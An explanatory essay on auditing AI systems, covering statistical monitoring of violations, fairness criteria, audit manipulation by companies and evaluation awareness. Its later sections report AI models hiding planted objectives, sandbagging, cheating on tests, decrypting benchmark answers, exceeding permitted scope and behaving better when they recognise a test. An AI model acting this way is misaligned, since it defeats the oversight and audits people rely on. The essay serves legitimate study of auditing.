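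The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all sixteen tries at a question had to be correct, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every try had to succeed. Consistency is the more relevant measure for a constraint, because a constraint has to hold every time.

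A model with an independent 3% chance of failure on each attempt would succeed sixteen times in a row only about 61% of the time. The top models did better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions produced 11 failures in total.

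If an agent's failures depend mainly on the prompt, running 30 prompts 100 times each gives evidence closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 10% than 0.1%. Running 3,000 different prompts once each is much better, although repeating some of them helps to show whether a compliant answer was luck.

Close variants of a question also need testing. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly on every attempt. A tester who had tried only those three would have missed the failure.

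The failure rates don't carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The test also measured correct answers rather than safety. But nothing about a safety constraint makes a model's failures more likely to be independent.

### Watching for violations during use

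Vadlamani and colleagues respond to changing use by doing much of the audit after release. They define auditing as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". Once somebody has made the constraint measurable, the auditor tracks the risk of a violation and intervenes when it passes an agreed threshold. The developer uses the results to update the system, and the audit succeeds if the updated system keeps the risk under control.

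The uncertainty arises partly because customers change what they ask for, logs are incomplete, and it may take weeks to learn whether an answer was harmful. When people work alongside the system, its mistakes can also be hard to separate from theirs. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for the approach but don't demonstrate it on a live product. They suggest using sequential statistics to obtain rigorous guarantees.

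Conventional significance tests are a poor fit for monitoring because an auditor wants to look at the results continually. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking such a test will eventually get a false alarm even if the system is fine. They instead treat the audit as a series of bets against the system.

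The auditor's score starts at 1. After each conversation, the auditor multiplies it by:

1 + λ(x − p0)

Here x is 1 if the conversation contained a violation and 0 if it didn't, p0 is the highest tolerable violation rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The auditor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Suppose the shop tolerates one violation in 1,000 conversations, so p0 is 0.001, and the auditor sets λ to 10. A clean conversation multiplies the score by 0.99 and a violation multiplies it by 10.99. If the agent violates the constraint in every hundredth conversation, the score develops like this:

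| Conversation | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Clean | 0.37 |
| 100 | Violation | 4.06 |
| 199 | Clean | 1.50 |
| 200 | Violation | 16.5 |
| 299 | Clean | 6.10 |
| 300 | Violation | 67.1 |

The alarm comes at the 300th conversation, after three violations.

The threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5%. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 10.99 + 0.999 × 0.99 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a score like this that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however long the auditor watches and whenever the auditor stops. The conversations don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a violation in each one, given everything before it, is at most p0.

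The size of the bet, λ, affects what the auditor can detect. Suppose the agent violates the constraint in every 500th conversation, which is twice the tolerable rate. With λ at 10, the score shrinks and the alarm never goes off. With λ at 1, it goes off at the 8,000th conversation. The auditor can change λ during the audit. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which uses the same formula to check labelled data, requires only that the auditor choose each bet before seeing the result and keep the score from becoming negative.

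This simple version also reacts slowly after a long run of clean conversations. After 3,000 of them, the score is so low that an agent that then started violating the constraint in every hundredth conversation would do so 24 times before the alarm. Zhou and colleagues include versions designed to detect a change partway through. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless the auditor has worked out which violation rates the monitor would have detected and how quickly.

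Monitoring also depends on somebody supplying x. This is fairly easy for the support agent, because software can compare each disclosure with the record of verification. It is much harder for a chatbot that must not help with weapons. The alarm in the table also came only after the agent had disclosed three records. Such a delay might be acceptable for small refunds, but not for a constraint where one violation could be catastrophic.

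Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor concentrate on groups of conversations that look risky, such as those in which a customer claims an emergency. In some of their experiments, the method reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. If the auditor finds a group in which the system performs too badly, the system isn't robust. Passing such an audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would be sure to find any failing group that was large enough, and Zhou and colleagues warn against making that claim for a weak auditor.

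### COMPAS and the choice of criterion

Better statistics can't settle a disagreement about what to measure. The best-known example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Larson, Mattu and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to compare COMPAS scores with what defendants did over the next two years (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, May 2016).

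COMPAS was right at similar rates for white defendants (59%) and black defendants (63%), but it made different mistakes for each group. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica took this difference in false positives as evidence of bias.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, used another criterion, the proportion of people rated as higher risk who went on to reoffend. That proportion was about the same for each race, so by that measure a high score meant the same thing for everyone. Vadlamani and colleagues reproduce an analysis that applied both criteria to the COMPAS data and supported both sides' claims.

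A made-up example shows how this can happen. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people with different rates of reoffending.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| People rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Of those rated high risk, how many reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Of those who don't reoffend, how many had a high-risk rating | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13%) |

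The COMPAS tool passes Northpointe's criterion but fails ProPublica's. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) shows that a conflict of this kind was unavoidable in the data, because the groups reoffended at different rates. More testing would only have measured the conflict more precisely.

Each criterion addresses a real concern. A judge wants to know how much to trust a high score, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting one anyway. ProPublica defended its analysis by arguing that the results look very different from the defendant's perspective. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, so the data can't determine which criterion to use.

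The choice also determines which mistakes in the data matter. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error by ProPublica raised the two-year reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the figures that Northpointe's criterion depends on but had little effect on the false positive rates.

A safety constraint can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the support agent has a million conversations in a day and gives records to ten impostors. That is 0.001% of all conversations, but if only 500 impostors tried, it is 2% of the attempts. The agent would meet a limit of 0.1% by the first calculation and exceed it by the second. Before testing starts, the criterion has to specify which conversations the rate is calculated from.

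### What an auditor can learn from inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure, but an auditor who wants evidence that no failure exists has to understand how the system works.

One example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, an auditor can try many conversations and look for bias in the answers. With inside access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use that activity to tell the two groups apart, the auditor has stronger reason to think the model won't treat them differently, including in conversations that nobody tested.

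Inside access also makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer. The auditor can also train a copy on a few new examples to see whether a dangerous ability returns, and test the model separately from the filters around it. Knowing how the company trained the model helps too, because a shortcut in the training data may suggest what to test.

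The permission check is the most useful thing to inspect in the support agent, because the 3/n limit doesn't apply to evidence that the check works. That evidence depends on whether the code the auditor read is the code in use, and whether there is another route to the database.

The model is much harder to inspect than the permission check. Casper and colleagues cite thorough explanations of how networks perform simple tasks, but acknowledge that scaling up these explanations is an open challenge. For a large model, inside access currently gives auditors better leads and stronger tests, but doesn't let them prove that a failure can't happen.

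*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more weight on black-box access, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show what the system does, and they work on any kind of model. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to query the system, but the two positions differ over whether queries are ever enough.

Srivastava derives mathematical limits on black-box auditors that an auditor with a good view of the model's internals can escape. Some of this advantage may come from better samples rather than the view inside, because Srivastava also lets the inside auditor see samples from real use, which the black-box auditor doesn't get.

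### Experiments with hidden behaviour

Researchers can compare auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

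This was encouraging, but the experiment had only one faulty model and four teams, and it didn't test whether the teams would wrongly flag a model without a fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that included such models. Two of its five models concealed their abilities in certain tests, and the other three merely had odd habits. Auditors who questioned the models and examined their internals classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two that concealed their abilities and wrongly flagged the other three. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

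Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every model that had been concealing its abilities. But it sometimes also improved models that had not been concealing anything, so it was better for recovering hidden abilities than for detecting which models had hidden them. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate error rates because they had only ten models across the practice and final games, and a single team of auditors.

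AuditBench made larger comparisons possible by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

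With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but slightly lowered the agent's success rate on the models with the most effective training against confession.

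These results count against the expectation that access to a model's internals will reveal hidden behaviour by itself. They arose partly because the agent often failed to use what the tools found. In one case, the internals of a model that cheated on programming tests pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might have followed the clue. The best black-box tool also needed more control over the target than customers of a public chatbot usually have.

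Other experiments show that how much a test can reveal depends heavily on the fault. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to tell a user what it had inferred about her gender, but its internals clearly showed the answer. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors with black-box access failed to detect a planted loyalty unless they knew whom the model favoured.

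Queries can be enough to find flaws in a simpler system. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws, such as a reversed risk factor, in 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Seeing the weights of two unflawed networks barely improved its descriptions of them. These models had 25 inputs and returned a number, so the auditor could vary the inputs systematically, which nobody can do with every possible message to a chatbot. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of these described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

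### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Most of these experiments test whether an auditor can identify a planted fault. A compliance audit is meant to determine whether violations are rarer than a stated limit, so a direct comparison of outside and inside access would have to test how well auditors can determine that with each kind of access.

Researchers could build many versions of the support agent, some that comply and others that violate the constraint at known rates between one conversation in 100 and one in a million. Some of the faults should come from ordinary training, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted ones may be easier to find. They would randomly assign audit teams to black-box or inside access, give them equal time and money, and ask each team whether the agent meets the limit. They would count how often teams failed a compliant agent as well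 as how often they missed violations.

If teams with black-box access did as well as teams with inside access, even when violations were too rare for random tests to catch, inside access would be hard to justify for this purpose. Casper and colleagues would have the evidence that AuditBench didn't provide if the teams with inside access were right much more often. The result might well differ between agents protected by a permission check and agents that rely on an instruction to the model.

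Auditors could use data from released products to check whether test prompts represent real use. Before each release, an auditor would publish the 95% upper limit on the product's violation rate, then later compare it with the rate the company found. If many more than 5% of products exceeded their limits, the tests were missing something about how people use the products. The comparison would need complete records of violations, which only the companies could supply. It would also be useless for constraints where even one violation would be unacceptable, so for those an auditor would have to rely on evidence about the safeguards.

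## How companies and products change when an audit is expected

Calculations like the 3/n limit depend on the auditor testing the same system that customers use, which may not happen if the company knows an audit is coming. Suppose the online shop learns in June that an auditor will test its support agent in September. The shop could fix the permission check for every channel and keep it fixed. It could fix only the chat window, which the auditor plans to test, and leave email as it is. Or it could connect the auditor to a stricter agent than the one its customers use. The auditor would find no violations in any of these cases, but only the full repair would protect every customer.

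### Progress on the audited task

*Actionable Auditing* found that the companies named in Gender Shades had become much better at classifying gender. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined whether such products did equally well on other tasks. In October 2019 they tested services from Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had covered, and from Clarifai, which had not been audited before. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. Each service had to guess the person's gender, guess their age to within eight years, name them, say whether they were smiling, and find the face in the picture. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

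| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each group had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap on gender is one photograph. The good results at Microsoft and Amazon therefore weren't limited to the parliamentary portraits of the earlier audits. Celebrities may be an easy case, though, because a company that trains software to name famous people has many pictures of them.

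Both companies' services predicted age far less accurately for darker-skinned women than for the group with the most accurate results. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix disparities only in the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the gender audits, so they might have been shrinking too. Age is also harder to guess than gender. Microsoft's service was right about age 74% of the time and about gender 99.9% of the time, so its accuracy on age had much more room to differ between groups. Clarifai's smaller age gap doesn't mean its service was good at guessing age, since it was right only 55% of the time. Buyers can still conclude that a good audit result on one task is weak evidence of good results on others.

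A company can also clean up the place a regulator checks. Reuters (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta did this with scam ads in Japan, where regulators were checking for scams by searching Meta's public Ad Library. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Japan did not adopt the rule Meta had feared, which would have required the company to verify every advertiser's identity, and Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

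Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Removing the ads did help users, but the library accurately reflects the platforms only if Meta cleaned the rest of the library as thoroughly as the results it expected regulators to see. A search for words that Meta had not anticipated would have been better evidence.

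Taiwan took a firmer approach and made platforms verify all advertisers or pay fines. Its digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%. But according to Reuters, Meta's analyses found that its system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. A company can therefore reduce harm where a regulator measures it while moving some of that harm elsewhere.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

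Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

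Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable emissions-measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and driving them along set routes on the road (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The findings led federal and Californian regulators to investigate and demand an explanation. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

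The researchers only had to measure the same pollutant in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. They didn't have to find the software or prove that anyone had cheated. According to slides from West Virginia University (2019), the project had about $69,000 in funding and luck played a major role. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, so a fairly cheap road test could have revealed the problem years earlier.

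Vadlamani and colleagues cite the case as a reason to audit AI systems after release as well as before. A company could similarly program an AI product to recognise an auditor's account, and some models can recognise a test without being programmed to.

### Testing many versions and reporting one

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A user sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

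Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of many scores tends to exaggerate how good a model is. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, which had looked about equally good in internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company replied that the difference between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to about 100 points from private testing, but LMArena objected that this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. Its own estimate was a gain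 of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users voted. It also planned to label some scores "provisional" until enough new votes had come in after release. (Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as they disclosed.)

LMArena is right that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. But the objection still holds despite the margin of error, because a developer who can discard bad scores benefits from the random variation that the margin measures.

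When an audit ends in a single pass or fail, no later votes can correct the result. If the support agent discloses a record in one conversation in 1,000, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a violation. Suppose the shop can privately test 27 equally faulty versions and choose which result to report. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75%. The auditor therefore needs a record of every attempt.

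Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the ranked version of a model was the one available to the public. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but some users thought it was worse than models ranked below it. One explanation, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, was that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". If so, collecting more votes on that version would not have shown how good the public one was.

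A company's choice among versions of a model can be hard to detect even from inside the company. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict things like whether a borrower will repay a loan. Many such models are about equally accurate overall but give different answers for particular people, so a company can train a large number of them and keep the one whose answers suit it. An auditor who has the code and training data can rebuild the chosen model and get exactly the same answers, because nobody has tampered with it. To detect the selection, the auditor would also need a plan, registered in advance, that lists which models the company will try and how it will choose between them.

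Altering a finished model by hand is more powerful but easier for an auditor with internal access to detect. Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision about almost any one person in four standard datasets while changing the model's overall error by less than 1%. Black-box queries wouldn't reveal the alteration, but an auditor with the code and training data could rebuild the original model and see that the two differed.

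### What a manipulation-proof audit requires

A company can also answer every question honestly and change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what an auditor would need to know to rule this out. They assume that the company can't contradict an answer it has already given, because the auditor could repeat the question and notice. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that the company might use, and that agrees with all the answers so far, has nearly the same value of the property the auditor is measuring. In symbols, the auditor's estimate μ̂ must satisfy

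|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every such model h, where μ(h) is the true value for that model and ε is the largest error the auditor will accept.

Suppose a lender approves all of its 200 male applicants and 160 of its 200 female applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor asks about 100 randomly chosen women, learns that the lender approves 80 of them, and correctly estimates the gap at 20 points. But the lender can still change its decisions about the other 100 women.

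| Decisions about the other 100 women | Women approved | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 20 points |
| All approved | 180 of 200 (90%) | 10 points |
| All refused | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 points |

The audit was accurate on the day, but its results allow the figure to be anywhere from 10 to 60 points afterwards. Each woman left out widens the range by half a point, so the auditor would have to ask about 180 of the 200 women to guarantee an estimate within 5 points.

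The auditor needs far fewer questions if the lender is committed to a simple rule, such as approving every woman whose income is above some cutoff. The auditor can sort the women by income, ask about the one in the middle, and halve the remaining list after each answer. Eight questions are enough to find the cutoff among 200 women, and the cutoff determines all the other decisions. The lender then can't change any decision without contradicting an answer or abandoning the rule.

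Modern models are rarely that simple. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions limits later changes to it better than random sampling. The auditor then learns nothing from the lender's answer about one woman that helps predict its answer about the next, and so can't narrow the possibilities by halving a list.

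They also measured how much accuracy a company would give up by choosing a model that is hard to audit. In experiments with four families of models and three datasets, the version hardest to audit was usually less than one percentage point below the most accurate version. But on the two larger datasets, the most accurate versions were relatively easy to audit, so a company that wanted the best model would often have chosen one that was easy to audit.

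Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room for change remains even if the auditor chooses the best possible questions. With two groups of equal size s, a company with a fully flexible model can widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of decisions it could reverse to widen the gap and B is the number of questions. The lender could refuse any of the 160 women it now approves, so after 100 questions it can still widen the gap by 60/200, or 30 points. This assumes that the auditor spends every question on a woman the lender approves, which the auditor can't know in advance. With the random sample above, the lender could widen the gap by 40 points.

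In Verma and colleagues' experiments, ordinary models left less room for change than this worst case. None of these studies tested a chatbot or measured how often companies change their models to exploit an audit. They show that a certificate based on a limited number of answers can't rule out such changes.

### Checking answers against private knowledge

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest company that gives the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. This is easier when regulators have to announce their audits, which is current practice according to the paper.

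Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor who has collected some cases with known right answers. A company with an unfair model must change some of its answers to look fair, and many of the changed answers will be wrong. If the company makes too many mistakes on the known cases, the auditor suspects manipulation. The auditor has to keep these cases private, because the researchers proved that the check fails if the company knows what its answers will be compared with. The company can then choose answers that look both fair and honest.

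Even private test cases only limit how much a company can hide, because an honest company's model also makes mistakes and the auditor must allow for some. A strict limit on mistakes may lead to accusations against an honest company with a mediocre model, while a loose one leaves room for manipulation.

A company may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit with 400 questions, half about each of two groups. If the gap between the groups' rates is one percentage point too large, the company can pass by changing two answers, since each change moves one group's rate by half a point. If the auditor has secretly obtained the true answers to 50 of the questions through the company's public service, the chance of catching a changed answer is only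 1 − (1 − 2/400)^50, or about 22%.

Godinot and colleagues propose having the company answer many more questions without telling it which ones will count. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval lets the auditor read the answers it has chosen without revealing which ones they are. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify many more answers, so it is more likely to contradict one that the auditor already knows. The method adds little computing and doesn't require changes to the model.

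### What each remedy costs

An unannounced test gives a company no time to prepare. An auditor can easily run one through ordinary customer accounts, but a large batch of unusual questions may reveal the audit, so the auditor has to spread them over many accounts and days. Using accounts this way may also breach the terms of service. Unannounced tests are much harder to arrange when they require inside access, because somebody at the company has to grant it and provide the files. An inspector would need legal authority to arrive without notice, and the company would have to keep its records ready all year.

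Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for a company to prepare for them. But a company that logs its traffic can see each question once the auditor has asked it, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the auditor's work, which they could do with Gender Shades. An auditor can compromise by publishing questions after replacing them.

Sampling real use is the closest equivalent of the road test of Volkswagen's cars. At the shop, the auditor would pick past conversations at random and check whether each disclosure followed a verification. Customers would lose some privacy, since the auditor may see their names and addresses, and the auditor would need time to judge each conversation. The auditor also has to control the selection. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a company that picks the sample can make it look representative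 and fair even when the full data are unfair. Larger samples make this harder, but they take more work to check.

Proof that the audited model is the deployed one would prevent the kind of substitution alleged with Maverick. The auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model serving customers. Calculating the fingerprint takes little computing, but it is much harder to establish that the company's servers really run that file. Cryptographic proofs can check this without revealing the model, but Godinot and colleagues warn that they may need a lot of computing and the company's active cooperation. Secure hardware can also help, if the auditor trusts its manufacturer.

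Even if the audited model and the deployed model have the same weights, the instructions or filters around them may differ. Proof of identity also wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the cars in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road. An auditor therefore needs evidence of identity to detect a substituted model, and evidence from real use to detect a product that behaves differently under test. For most companies, I expect the auditor would do better to start by drawing a modest sample of real use.

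Audits that examine how a company works may encourage more lasting improvement. Raji and colleagues cite studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia in which inspectors looked at companies' internal procedures as well as the documents they submitted. Afterwards, the companies paid more of the tax they owed.

### Finding out how common it is

The known cases can't show how often companies manipulate audits, because researchers and journalists write about the companies that were caught. Successful manipulation produces the same clean result as honest compliance.

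A regulator could measure special treatment by choosing audited products at random and sending each one the same kinds of questions through both the official audit channel and ordinary accounts. It would randomly assign questions to the two channels and send them over the same period. Because companies often run several versions of a product at once, the regulator would also compare ordinary accounts with each other to see how much answers normally differ. If answers through the audit channel were consistently safer across many products, special treatment would be common.

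Detecting small differences would take a lot of testing. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to about 20% of a set of difficult questions, the regulator would need roughly 25,000 questions in each channel for a good chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference. The two changed answers in the 400-question example would be even harder to find this way. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, the regulator could instead ask identical questions in both channels and look for any mismatch.

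Detecting narrow improvement requires a different experiment, with measurements before and after companies learn what will be audited. Auditors would privately test several tasks at many companies, then choose one task at random for each company and tell the company that they will publish results for that task. A year later they would test all the tasks again. If the announced tasks improved and the others didn't, companies were working only on what they expected auditors to measure. If the other tasks also improved, and by more than at similar companies that received no announcement, the audits had a wider effect. *Saving Face* couldn't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no earlier measurements of age, names or smiles.

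## How AI models behave when they recognise a test

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which had to be programmed to detect an emissions test. This can happen because tests often contain made-up companies, familiar benchmark questions or other details that are rare in real use. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness.

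An audit can still be valid if the model recognises that it is being tested. If the online shop's support agent recognised every test conversation but handled real ones the same way, the auditor's results would be accurate. They would be misleading if the agent handled real conversations differently, and the auditor might not be able to tell.

### Telling a test from real use

Needham and colleagues measured this ability in a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the team used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from basic chats to complex agent tasks. Leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, distinguished tests from real use nearly as well as people did, particularly in agent tasks. The Decoder also reports that the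 models could often identify a test's purpose from clues such as its formatting. But they tended to overestimate the chance that they were being tested.

That last finding affects how to read the figures companies publish. A model that took everything for a test would recognise every real test, even if it couldn't tell tests from ordinary use. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a model mistakes ordinary use for a test, as well as how often it recognises real tests.

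A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also be dangerous, because it may attack a real server that it mistakes for a practice target. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, Britain's AI Security Institute notes that this may already have happened. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies exceeded their permitted scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated.

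### Whether recognition changes what a model does

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone when Apollo Research tested it in 2025, but Apollo couldn't rule out that the low rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Recognising a test can also help a model cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure information on the web, recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

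Both examples suggest that tests make models look better than they are, but OpenAI found the opposite when it compared tests with real use directly. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

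Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring raised the rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong. So a model may know that it is being tested and still do badly because it has misjudged what the tester wants.

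A small experiment on a newer model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

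The line announced a test but also implied that the test was about behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the objective, as the agents in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment did. The result comes from one task, chosen because it had shown the most telling change, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, an auditor who explains a test's purpose could make a model look about five times as safe.

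### When the model recognises the user

A model may also react to the person using it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model a logged-in user's email address, so an auditor who uses a work account may reveal their identity.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in a study that the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published in August 2026. They kept the tasks fixed and changed the user's name, email address and background. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict what they would do in a dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a request that might be harmful.

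For the famous AI people, the average effects were small but very unlikely to be chance. Compared with ordinary users:

- Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do in the dilemma.
- Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower.
- It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.
- It wrote out reasoning more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests.

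Requests from invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller changes in the same direction. Krywko discussed the results with Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, and reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American) that answers to AI-lab employees tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning. "Cautious" here mostly means less confident. Claude refused borderline requests from famous AI people about as often as those from anyone else.

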